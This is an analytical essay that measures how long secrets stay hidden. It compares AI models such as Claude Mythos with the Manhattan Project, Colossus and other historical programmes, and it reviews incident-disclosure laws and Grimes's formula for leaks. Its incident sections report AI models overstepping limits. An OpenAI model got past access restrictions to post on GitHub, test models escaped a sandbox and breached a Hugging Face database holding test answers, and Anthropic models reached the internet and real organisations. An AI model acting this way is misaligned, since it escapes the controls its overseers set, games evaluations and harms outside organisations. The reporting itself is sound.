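AI companies rarely publish when they finished training a model. The start of internal use is often a better point from which to measure the delay before disclosure, because that is when the company begins to benefit from a model its rivals do not have. But that date is public for only a few models.

| Model | Earliest date known | When the public learned of it | Lag |
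|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Training finished, August 2022 | Release, March 2023 | 7 months |
| Claude Mythos (Anthropic) | Early version in internal use, 24 February 2026 | Press report, 26 March; full account from Anthropic, 7 April | 30 days; 42 days |
| "Spud" (OpenAI) | Initial training finished by late March 2026 | Press reports, by late March | Unknown |
| Long-running research model (OpenAI) | In internal use by about 11 May 2026 | Announcement of a mathematical result, later in May | At least a week or so |
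| Pre-release model in the Hugging Face incident (OpenAI) | In testing by 11 July 2026 | OpenAI's statement, 21 July | At least 10 days |

The true lags for OpenAI's 2026 models may be much longer, because staff could have been using them for some time before the first date outsiders can establish. GPT-4's seven-month lag is not directly comparable with the later figures, because it runs to the day customers could use the model, while they run only to the day the public heard of one. The table also omits any model that a company trained, used and never mentioned.

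### How Claude Mythos became public

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, saw early signs in training that Mythos would be unusually capable. The *System Card* (2026) for the model says the company held a 24-hour internal review, its first of this kind, to check that Mythos would not damage the company's own systems. Staff began using an early version on 24 February. The risk report Anthropic published that month did not disclose Mythos and discussed no model more capable than Claude Opus 4.6.

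*Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) revealed the model on 26 March. Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files open to anyone through its blog publishing system, which made uploaded files public unless someone changed a setting. Anthropic blamed "human error". Two security researchers, Roy Paz of LayerX and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, had separately found the files.

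Many of the files were unused images and logos, and one described a private retreat for European chief executives. Another was a draft blog post announcing that Anthropic had finished training Claude Mythos, its most powerful model so far. The draft warned that the model was "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". After Fortune told Anthropic about the files, the company closed them to the public and confirmed it was testing a new model with a few customers.

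The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) describes two versions of the draft, one calling the model Mythos and the other Capybara. Anthropic had apparently not settled on a name, and it forgot to change the subtitle of the Capybara version, which still said Mythos.

The leak probably brought the news forward by a few weeks at most. The draft already had headings and a publication date, which suggests that Anthropic was preparing a launch, and the company published the Mythos system card 12 days after the press report. It said then that it would not make the model generally available, mainly because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, the company offered selected organisations access for defensive work.

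The files revealed Mythos's existence and some of Anthropic's own claims about what it could do. Nolan's report does not suggest that they contained the weights or the training method. Customers were already testing Mythos before the leak, so a rival could have heard of it from one of them, though there is no public evidence that any did. The public version of Anthropic's risk report on Mythos still leaves out passages that would make misuse easier or reveal commercially sensitive information.

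Five days after the Mythos story, Fortune (2026) reported a second mistake by Anthropic, which had released about 500,000 lines of the source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. This exposed a content secret, since competitors could read how the product worked. But the code does not include the weights of the models the tool runs, so copying it would not give a competitor Mythos.

### Models that stay inside the company

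In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. Two months later, on 20 July, the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that the same model had misbehaved. It was a general-purpose model designed to work by itself for very long periods. In one test its users told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat system, but it got past the restrictions on outside access and also posted them on GitHub, a public website where programmers share code.

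OpenAI paused internal access to the model, added monitoring and restored limited access several weeks before it publicly disclosed any of this. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* puts the delay between the GitHub post and the disclosure at ten weeks or more. If so, the model was posting its results by about 11 May, and OpenAI celebrated its mathematics later that month without mentioning the problem.

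The post also leaked research. OpenAI's model had been working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it had found a better method. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in a series of record-breaking entries. One of these entries, which credited OpenAI's post, came from Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that another company was testing on the same contest. Secret programmes already had to worry about leaks by staff, but OpenAI now also had to worry about what its model might publish by itself.

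The evidence for a wider gap between internal and public models is less direct. On 24 November 2026, citing more than two dozen unnamed sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than the ones they sold. The sources also said the models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some people inside and outside the companies wanted to keep future models for internal use only, while others wanted to stop training new ones.

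"Far more powerful" is imprecise, and staff who want slower development have a reason to emphasise the danger, but some public evidence supports the claim. Mills mentions that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts also came from an unreleased model. These results are all in mathematics, so they do not show how large the gap is in other fields.

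In the statements Mills quotes, neither company disputed that stronger models exist. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it had delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security. The secret is now shallow in Scheppele's sense, because outsiders know that there are stronger models but not how strong they are or how long the companies have had them.

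### How long accidents and thefts stayed hidden

| Event | When it happened | When the company knew | When the public knew | Public lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at OpenAI's internal forum | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | July 2024 | At least 15 months |
| Leak of Meta's Llama weights | About 3 March 2023 | Within days | Same day | None |
| Linwei Ding's theft from Google | From 2022 | December 2023 | March 2024 | About 2 years |
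| Anthropic models reach outside systems in tests | From April 2026 | By late July | 30 July 2026 | 3 to 4 months |
| OpenAI model posts results on GitHub | By about 11 May 2026 | Soon afterwards | 20 July 2026 | At least 10 weeks |
| AI access to a Medicare portal | June 2026 | August | After 10 September 2026 | At least 10 weeks |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | 16 July (intrusion), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | 3 to 10 days |
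| Recording device at OpenAI | About 28 September 2026 | About 30 September | 13 October 2026 | About 15 days |

The intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, became public quickly because the company reported it. OpenAI had been testing how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks. One was a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards, and the other was a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into a Hugging Face database that held answers to the test.

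According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack took place on 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its models were probably responsible. OpenAI could choose when to disclose the GitHub post, but it could not control when an attack on another company became public.

The Medicare case took much longer. In June, an AI system gained access to a portal of Medicare, the American government's health insurance programme mainly for older people. Its developer discovered this in August and told the government on 10 September, before the public heard. Most of the delay came before the discovery, and a promise to report promptly would not have shortened that part.

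Anthropic also had trouble finding out what its models had done. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that the company searched about 481 million records of its models' work and identified four cybersecurity tests, all built by the same outside partner, in which models had reached the open internet. Anthropic published its first account of such incidents on 30 July and a further one on 9 September. Anadolu Agency reported in July that the incidents dated back to April and that the models had breached three real organisations.

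A month after the second account, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported less serious cases. In one, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some of the websites involved belonged to American federal, state or local agencies, and Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company called the real-world impact minimal. It withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders cannot easily check its assessment.

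### Break-ins, leaks and alleged copying

In early 2023 a hacker got into a forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work. The company told its employees and board that April, but the public learned of the break-in only when The New York Times reported it in July 2024. According to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the policy research group IAPS, OpenAI chose not to notify the authorities because it judged that the hacker was acting alone, without any link to a foreign government.

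According to a Reuters report of November 2026, carried by NDTV, the hacker took details about GPT-4, but OpenAI says the hacker reached only chat channels open to the whole company. This is limited reassurance, since some employees were complaining that too much sensitive information was available to everyone.

Meta began offering the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers on 24 February 2023. About a week later, somebody posted them online for anyone to download, The Verge reported. Nobody needed to break into Meta's servers, because the company had shared the weights with too many people to control what each of them did. Meta let the public download the next version, Llama 2, that July.

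IAPS considers weights easier to defend than ideas in one respect, their size. An employee can carry a training idea to a rival in their head, but nobody can memorise the weights or pass them on in conversation, and an intruder would have trouble moving such large files out of a data centre unnoticed. But a thief who does obtain the weights can use the model at once, whereas Soviet scientists who received a bomb design still had to produce the plutonium.

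The best-documented theft of AI secrets is Linwei Ding's. Google hired Ding as a software engineer in 2019, and his job gave him access to confidential information about its supercomputing data centres. Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Kineski državljanin uhapšen u SAD zbog krađe Guglove tehnologije veštačke inteligencije* summarises the indictment, which alleged that he began copying files to a personal account in 2022. Within weeks, a Chinese technology company offered to make him its chief technology officer. He later founded a Chinese AI company, and did not tell Google about the offer or the company he founded.

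Ding resigned on 26 December 2023. Three days later Google learned that he had presented himself as a chief executive at an investors' conference in Beijing. Security footage showed that a colleague had made it look as if Ding was at the office when he was in China. The US Department of Justice announced charges in March 2024, alleging that he had stolen more than 500 files.

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of stealing the material for China's benefit. Most other claims about spying at AI companies have not been proved in court. The verdict does not establish how much any Chinese developer gained from the files. The Chinese companies had access to Ding well over a year before Google suspected him, so the rival lag was far shorter than the public lag.

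Companies have also accused rivals of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. Anthropic made similar accusations in February 2026 against DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

These are allegations by competitors, and no court has tested them. The accusing companies can see who used their services, but outsiders cannot inspect their records. Even if the accusations are true, distillation differs from the other cases because the copier sees only what paying customers see. A company can prevent it completely only by not selling access to the model, so internal deployment protects against copying as well as misuse.

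### The recording device at OpenAI

On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device behind a television in a conference room. The company concluded that someone had planted it two days earlier. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), executives often used the room to discuss confidential research, product plans and dealings with the government.

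On 9 October, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications. The maximum sentence is five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to The National's *Prosecutors call Saudi suspect and ex-OpenAI worker Abdulrahman Alfozan 'an ongoing danger'* (2026). Alfozan has pleaded not guilty.

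He is not charged with espionage or the theft of trade secrets, though prosecutors have made broader claims in arguing that he should stay in custody. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) reports their allegation that a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI venture in Saudi Arabia. He also had a one-way ticket there for 12 October. Prosecutors acknowledged that he might have wanted to help a foreign government, advance his own business prospects, or both, according to Khaleej Times' *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026).

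On 23 November, prosecutors also claimed to have found hundreds of audio files on the engineer's computer, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). They said dozens were recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September, many about possible trade secrets. They also reported a photograph of a confidential document about a partnership between OpenAI and another company. If the recordings are what prosecutors say they are, the eavesdropping began weeks before the date OpenAI gave for the device, and the delay before public disclosure was closer to six weeks than to two.

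Alfozan denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia. His lawyer says he has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government and that he gave investigators access to his phone. He was applying for American citizenship and had an interview scheduled for 6 November.

The courts have so far ruled only on whether to keep Alfozan in custody. Judge Alex Tse ordered him held without bail on 19 October because he might flee. In November a second judge, Vince Chhabria, questioned whether he should remain in custody unless the government disclosed evidence that might support a more serious charge. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. A recording of executives would be more useful for learning about OpenAI's progress and plans than for copying a model.

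### Complaints about access inside OpenAI

Several former OpenAI employees told Reuters that the discovery of the device did not surprise them. According to five unnamed people, staff had been warning the company's leaders and board about lax security since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. OpenAI kept most of its code in one place, so anyone who could read it could also see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The volume of code may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search it for them.

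Some of the critics are named. According to three unnamed people, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at the company, wrote a memo in 2023 called "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and shared it with some board members after that year's break-in. Will DePue, who resigned in April 2026, wrote publicly that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition was so intense.

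OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls. It said the shared code did not include the weights or critical details of its models. It also said it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools, which three of the unnamed people said it had not done before. One person said the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August.

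OpenAI's reply disputes how much of the information mattered, but does not contradict the main complaint that staff could see a great deal they did not need. On the Manhattan Project, Groves accepted that compartmentalisation would slow the work. DePue's remark suggests that OpenAI made the opposite choice, in an industry where researchers expect to discuss their work and can easily move to a competitor.

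Two security companies have also claimed to have broken into AI developers. Hacktron AI said three of its researchers used an Anthropic model in July 2026 to enter several OpenAI employees' accounts, and reached the shared code. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to prevent similar attacks. In late October Cathedral Systems said it had got into Anthropic's systems, including channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic described the data more narrowly, as business contacts and basic account records. Both companies sell security or are trying to, so they had a reason to publicise their success, while a foreign intelligence service would have kept quiet.

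### What companies must disclose, and when

New laws set deadlines for telling governments about serious incidents, but they leave most decisions about telling the public to the companies.

| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting an incident | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, an appropriate authority such as the police |
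| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | State government |
| EU, AI Act | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code, depending on the harm | European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

State laws define an incident narrowly. In California, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. Deception by a model counts only if it materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, called the Hugging Face intrusion perhaps the most striking AI security incident to date, but said it apparently would not have qualified under the laws of California, New York or Illinois.

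The deadlines also start only when a company discovers or identifies an incident. In the Medicare case, between 10 and 40 days passed from the discovery in August to the report on 10 September. New York's 72-hour limit would have shortened this delay if the law had been in force and had covered the incident. It would not have shortened the weeks between June and August when nobody had noticed the incident.

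California and New York also require developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use. In California, the largest developers must send the state a summary of these risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. An early version of the bill would have made the summaries public, but legislators dropped that provision after companies opposed it. According to Transformer, one adviser reviews the summaries, and the law sets no minimum standard for their contents. Illinois will require outside audits from January 2028, but the auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety plan, not whether the plan is adequate.

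California requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, so the requirement does not apply while the model stays inside the company. The EU's AI Act comes closer to limiting secrecy about a model's existence. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, or of learning that it will do so. But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market. Its preamble suggests that a model used purely for internal processes can fall outside the Act if those processes are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights.

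## What made some lags short and others long

Britain hid Colossus for more than 30 years, while Anthropic hid Claude Mythos for about a month. The table lists these and 16 other secrets. "At most" marks an upper limit where nobody has established when a rival found out. A dash means the lag is unknown or does not apply.

| Secret, and date counted from | Rival lag | Public lag | Technical lag | How the secret ended |
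|---|---|---|---|---|
| American bomb project, October 1939 | A little over 2 years | 5 years 10 months | 5 years 10 months for general methods, longer for weapon design | Soviet spies; use at Hiroshima; the Smyth Report |
| Plutonium route to a bomb, May 1940 | 2 months (Germany); 2 years 10 months (Soviet Union) | 5 years 3 months | 5 years 3 months | German rediscovery; Soviet spies; the Smyth Report |
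| Venona code-breaking, February 1943 | 2 to 3 years | 52 years | – | Soviet agent; official release |
| Colossus, February 1944 | At most 28 years | 31 years 8 months | 56 years 4 months | Veterans' talk; official release |
| First Soviet bomb test, August 1949 | 5 to 11 days | 25 days | – | Radioactive debris |
| Hydrogen bomb principle, early 1951 | About 3 years | None (programme already public) | 28½ years | Soviet rediscovery; American amateurs |
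| CORONA, August 1960 | At most 2 years | 18 years (spy satellites in general); 34½ years (CORONA) | 34½ years (photographs) | Inference from launches and orbits; official release |
| Public-key cryptography, January 1970 | At most 6 years 5 months | 27 years 11 months | 6 years 5 months | Academic rediscovery; official release |
| Biopreparat, 1973 | 16 years | 19 years | Not ended | Defector; admission by a new government |
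| South Africa's bombs, 1974 | 3 years | 3 years (suspected); 19 years (confirmed) | – | Satellite photographs; official admission |
| Stealth research, 1974 | About 1 year | About 1 year | Over 14 years | Trade magazines; official announcement |
| Differential cryptanalysis, 1974 | At most 16 years | 20 years | 16 years | Academic rediscovery; a designer's account |
| Iraq's calutrons, about 1982 | 9 years | 9 years | None (method published in 1945) | Military defeat; defector; inspectors |
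| Natanz plant, about 2000 | At most 2 years | 2 years | – | Foreign intelligence; opposition group |
| Syria's reactor, about 2001 | 6 years | 7 years | – | Photographs from inside |
| Bird-flu experiments, September 2011 | None | None | 9 months | Publication in journals |
| GPT-4, August 2022 | At most 7 months | 7 months | Not ended | Commercial release |
| Claude Mythos, February 2026 | At most 30 days | 30 days | Not ended | Unprotected files |

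Rivals knew within about three years in 12 of the 18 cases. The public often found out much later, and for Venona, CORONA and public-key cryptography it found out more than a decade after rivals did.

A task force of the Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the Pentagon, guessed that tightly controlled information would stay secret for perhaps five years on average, and advised against counting on more than one year for vital information. Most of the rival lags fit this guess, since only those for Biopreparat, Iraq's calutrons and Syria's reactor certainly exceeded five years. The technical lags fit it badly. For example, the hydrogen bomb principle, which task force member Edward Teller had helped find, was already 19 years old in 1970 and stayed unpublished for another nine years.

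The task force also thought that classification sometimes worked better against friends than against enemies, as it did with Venona. Vannevar Bush, who had led American military research during the Second World War, was more optimistic about secrecy. Quist quotes him as saying that it "flies in the face of the facts" to claim that no secret lasts long. His example was American work on detecting submarines with pulses, which had stayed secret for years before the war.

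### People and buildings

Pozen expected secrets to leak sooner as more people learned them. Public-key cryptography fits this pattern, because only a few mathematicians and engineers knew about the British work. But Biopreparat had about 30,000 staff and stayed hidden from rivals for 16 years. Having few insiders also doesn't prevent rediscovery. Very few Americans knew of Turner's plutonium paper in May 1940, and German physicists had the same idea two months later.

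Quist offers a formula for the chance that secret information reaches an adversary. It multiplies the number of people who know the information by how often each of them communicates, how many copies they make and how many unauthorised people receive each copy. It also accounts for checks on outgoing messages and the chance that a recipient will pass the information to an adversary. For overheard conversations, he thinks the risk rises with the square of the number of insiders, because the number of possible pairs grows at roughly that rate. Ten people can form 45 pairs, and 100 people can form 4,950. He concludes that staff talking in insecure places are probably a major source of leaks.

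A programme's size affects the lag less than one would expect, partly because the lag also depends on how likely listeners are to pass the information on. Manhattan Project workers talked a good deal, but few of their listeners had any contact with Germany or Japan. Biopreparat's employees had even less chance of talking to a foreigner.

A large site helps rivals discover a programme only if they are looking for the site and cannot easily explain it as something else. Large sites should still be easier to find than ideas, and rivals learned of South Africa's test site and the Natanz plant within three years. But American analysts saw Syria's reactor building in satellite photographs without recognising it, Biopreparat's factories could pass for vaccine plants, and Germany never discovered what the Americans were doing at Oak Ridge and Hanford.

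### Using the thing, and looking for it

Using a secret technology shortens the lag only when outsiders can see the effects. The public learned of the American and Soviet bombs 21 and 25 days after their first tests, and in both cases the owner had done something that outsiders could observe. Colossus was in heavy use, but the Germans could not tell that somebody was reading their messages. The Air Force flew the F-117 only at night and did not acknowledge it for seven years. An AI company can use a model internally without outsiders noticing, but OpenAI had to explain its unreleased model within days of the attack on Hugging Face.

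The Manhattan Project is the best test of how much a rival's spying matters, because the Soviet Union and Germany faced the same secret and the same precautions. Soviet intelligence looked for the project and knew of it by early 1942, while Germany hardly looked and was surprised by Hiroshima. The number of workers and the size of the factories were the same for both rivals, so they cannot explain the difference.

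Effort was not always enough to uncover a programme quickly. American agencies suspected a Soviet germ weapons programme after the anthrax deaths of 1979, but did not learn its real size until a defector arrived ten years later. They also watched Iraq closely but missed the calutrons because they expected more modern machines. Soviet officials, by contrast, could learn about stealth by subscribing to the right magazines.

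### Outsiders close to the same result

The technical lag depends heavily on how many capable people are working on a problem. The Defense Science Board's task force thought that a reasonably sophisticated group could easily rediscover some kinds of technical information once it decided the effort was worthwhile. Diffie, Hellman and Merkle were all working on the problem GCHQ had already solved, and the general idea was public within six and a half years. Few people outside governments studied ciphers in 1974, and differential cryptanalysis took 16 years to emerge.

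Colossus is an extreme case of a long lag. The method for breaking the German cipher stayed unpublished until Britain released it in 2000, perhaps because outsiders had little reason after 1945 to work out how to break an obsolete cipher.

France is the clearest case against this explanation. The country had able physicists but tested its first hydrogen bomb almost 16 years after the United States did. Other priorities may explain some of the delay, but when the French physicist Michel Carayol proposed the right idea, his colleagues overlooked it. Being close to the result did not help them, because they could not tell which of their ideas was correct.

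### Who wants the secret to end

Owners often disclose a secret because they gain from it. OpenAI could not sell GPT-4 without telling customers that it existed, and Anthropic was already preparing to announce Mythos when its files leaked. But both companies can sell a product without explaining how it works, so they still withhold their training methods. The Soviet Union and Iraq had no comparable reason to announce weapons they had promised not to build. The Soviet government also wanted to hide its first atomic test but could not contain the radioactive debris.

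A change of government ended some of the longest secrets. Yeltsin admitted the Soviet germ weapons programme after the Soviet Union collapsed, and de Klerk revealed South Africa's bombs shortly before the end of apartheid. Ordinary elections have had less effect. Colossus remained officially secret through several changes of party in Britain, probably because the same agency advised each new government. A new government can also try to restore an old secret, as Russian officials have by again calling Biopreparat's work defensive.

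Loss of value shortens lags less than one might expect, because somebody still has to decide to release the information. By 1994 the American government held an estimated 1.5 billion pages of classified material that were at least 25 years old. Quist describes earlier attempts to make secrets expire. In 1961 President Kennedy ordered the automatic declassification of one group of documents after 12 years, and a later order set six years as the general rule. Programme managers exempted many documents, reportedly because they had too few competent staff to judge what still needed protection, and the next order dropped the limit. President Clinton introduced a 25-year rule in 1995, with exceptions, but nuclear weapons information has no expiry date.

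### Grimes's formula for leaks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long a large group can keep a secret. He wanted to test claims such as the one that NASA faked the Moon landings, but his reasoning can apply to weapons programmes too. Suppose *N* people know a secret, each has a small chance *p* of revealing it in a given year, and a single leak is enough to expose it. After *t* years the chance of at least one leak is roughly

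1 − e<sup>−*pNt*</sup>.

Grimes estimated *p* from three American scandals: PRISM, the National Security Agency (NSA) internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013; the Tuskegee study, in which health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis; and unsound forensic tests at the FBI. For each, he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached 50 per cent by the time the secret came out.

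| Secret | People | Years before exposure | Estimated leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| FBI forensic tests | 500 | 6 | 245 |

He used the lowest estimate of the leak rate, about four in a million per person per year, which assumes that conspirators are good at keeping secrets. The figure can be checked using PRISM, which 30,000 people had to keep secret for six years, or 180,000 person-years. If there was an even chance of a leak over that time, the rate is 3.85 in a million.

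The small difference from 4.09 comes from Grimes's fuller formula, in which 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup> replaces *pN*. As Ross explains in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, this expression is the probability that somebody leaks within a year. Grimes treats it as the average number of leaks per year, which, unlike a probability, can exceed one. His formula therefore gives any secret at least a 37 per cent chance of surviving its first year, however many people know it. The simpler version avoids this problem and is better for very large groups.

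Grimes later corrected another error. For groups whose size changed, he had multiplied the number of years by the leak rate at the end of the period. As conspirators died, the calculated chance that the secret had already leaked could fall, which makes no sense because a leak cannot be undone. One of his curves peaked at 38 per cent after 29 years and then declined. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) adds up the leak rate over the whole period. The change does not affect his value of *p* or his results for groups of constant size. He used the corrected method with essentially the same leak rate in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021).

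If the Manhattan Project involved 125,000 people for three years, *pNt* is about 1.5 and the chance of at least one leak is 78 per cent (70 per cent by Grimes's fuller formula). The project stayed hidden from the general public until Hiroshima, but a 22 per cent chance of no leak is too high for that outcome to refute the model.

The model fits the record of leaks less well. It predicts one or two leaks, while FAS reported that the project's security officers handled more than 1,500 cases. The two figures count different things, because Grimes means a leak that exposes the whole secret, whereas the officers investigated any careless remark. The model also doesn't account for Fuchs or Hall, who gave Moscow the most valuable information of all without the American public learning about the bomb.

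### Objections to the formula

*Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) argues that a leak often fails to expose a secret because people do not believe it or cannot tell it from a rumour. Several cases support this. Raper told the readers of a Cleveland newspaper about Los Alamos in 1944, but thought the scientists might be making a beam to stop aircraft engines. Beria suspected that accurate reports from his own spies were a trick. American accusations about the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak were correct, yet some experts accepted the Soviet denial for years.

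Hagen also objects to counting everyone in an organisation as a conspirator. Grimes assumed that all 411,000 people working for NASA in 1965 would have known about a faked Moon landing, but Hagen thinks a few hundred might have been enough to fake one. Most Manhattan Project workers did not know they were building a bomb. Counting only the project's 6,000 to 10,000 scientists lowers the estimated chance of a leak in three years to between 7 and 12 per cent.

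That estimate is probably too low. Grimes obtained *p* by dividing by the NSA's entire staff, but far fewer people would have known about PRISM, so the leak rate among those who knew must have been higher. If his figure is applied to a whole workforce, the errors partly cancel, provided a similar share of each workforce knew the secret.

A single leak rate for every organisation is harder to defend. Biopreparat had about as many staff as the NSA, but its secret lasted 16 years, compared with six for the NSA's. Snowden could go abroad and approach a newspaper, which Soviet scientists could not easily do. Grimes accepts that the leak rate, *p*, will vary with how committed people are to the secret, and his three estimates of it differ by a factor of 60.

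Ross adds that Grimes's formula cannot rule out a small conspiracy that never needs new members. If 20 people at GCHQ had known about public-key cryptography for 28 years, the chance of a leak would have been about 0.2 per cent. Academics still published the method after working it out for themselves, but the formula covers only leaks by insiders.

### The secrets missing from the table

Hagen, following the philosopher David Coady, points out that it is impossible to give an example of a secret that is still being kept, however many there may be. The average lag among known cases is therefore lower than the true average. Suppose ten secret programmes began 30 years ago. Five came out after 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years, and the other five are still secret. A historian who knows only about the first five will calculate an average lag of six years, but the true average is at least 18.

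Grimes's leak rate has the same bias, because he calculated it only from secrets that came out. He acknowledges this but expects his generous head counts to outweigh it. That may be true, but nobody can check without knowing how many secrets never came out.

The bias is greatest for recent cases. Colossus is old enough to appear in the table with a technical lag of 56 years, but a secret that began in 2026 can appear only if it came out within months. The table would omit a model that an AI company built in 2024 and has kept hidden since. The short lags for AI models are therefore weak evidence that companies are worse at keeping secrets than governments were.

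Other errors make lags look too long. Historians are more likely to write about a remarkable secret such as Colossus than about a minor one that leaked within a week. The rival lag also ends at the earliest known leak, and there may have been an earlier one. Historians took over 70 years to learn that Oscar Seborer had spied at Los Alamos, and they still cannot identify everyone in the Venona messages. An individual rival lag is best read as an upper limit, even though the average for all secrets is probably too low.

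A fairer sample would include every secret programme that an agency began in a given period. Researchers could then count how many leaked before the agency opened its files. Large releases of old documents could make such a count possible, although agencies may keep the most sensitive files closed.

### What secrecy costs its keeper

The secrecy that produces a long lag can also mislead the government that imposes it. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe how secrecy led to American mistakes about the atomic bomb after 1945. Groves expected the American monopoly to last a long time. Bush, Conant and Szilard thought the Soviet Union could find high-grade uranium and build a bomb fairly soon, but compartmentalisation rules kept them from arguing their case. Groves could also dismiss critics by saying they did not know the facts, and by early 1946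 he had persuaded Truman of his view.

Military planners knew too little as well. In a January 1946 plan, they listed 17 Soviet cities as targets and estimated that the Air Corps would need 98 atomic bombs, with another 98 in reserve. At the end of that year the United States had about seven. None of the bases in the plan had the pits needed to load atomic bombs onto aircraft. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, complained officially that Groves was withholding intelligence from them.

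Groves might have been just as wrong, and just as persuasive, in an open debate. The public was wrong in the opposite direction. About 60 per cent of Americans surveyed by October 1947 thought the Soviet Union was already making atomic bombs in quantity. But secrecy made both errors harder to correct, because people with better information could not use it in an argument. Zaidi and Dafoe also recognise that secrecy can help diplomacy. It let President Nixon, for example, approach China without first defending the idea in public.

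Congress created the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy in 1994, with Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan as chairman. Its unanimous report of March 1997 described secrecy as a form of government regulation that can leave policymakers poorly informed and keep the public from holding them to account. Moynihan reported that officials created about 400,000 new Top Secret items a year.

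The commission helped bring about the release of the Venona messages, whose secrecy is a good example of the harm it described. Moscow knew about the code-breaking, but Truman apparently did not, and he believed that Republicans had invented the Soviet spy problem for political gain. Prosecutors in the spy trials lacked some of the best evidence, and defenders of the Rosenbergs spent decades arguing that the government had framed them. Publishing Venona sooner would have shown Moscow exactly which messages the Americans had read. By the 1970s, however, that was a weak reason to keep the messages secret, since they were about 30 years old.

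Secrecy can also make people repeat work. The builders of ENIAC, for example, had to prove again what Colossus had shown about valves. The Defense Science Board's task force claimed that the American lead in computers and microwave electronics grew after the government decided in 1946 to release wartime research. The task force did not show how those industries would have developed without that decision, and its members were scientists and engineers, who tend to favour openness. The claim is still plausible, because many more people could build on the research once it was public.

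The task force warned that hiding a weapon's weaknesses could prevent the people responsible for it from noticing or repairing them. Some members wanted complete openness, but they agreed the country would not accept it. They proposed instead to classify as much as 90 per cent less scientific and technical information, normally for only one to five years, and to protect what remained classified more strictly. Twenty-seven years later, the Moynihan Commission also concluded that the government could protect its important secrets better if it kept fewer secrets.

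## Could a large AI project stay secret? The comparison with nuclear programmes

People who write about controlling AI often look to the atomic bomb for guidance. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that a bomb is a weapon, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy, and that AI is digital and hard to detect. Hatz thinks the comparison can help even where the two fields differ, because it can show why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. The differences matter a great deal for secrecy because, although a very large data centre is about as hard to hide as a uranium plant, finding one reveals much less about what its owner is doing.

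### The two fields compared

| | Atomic bomb programmes | Large AI projects |
|---|---|---|
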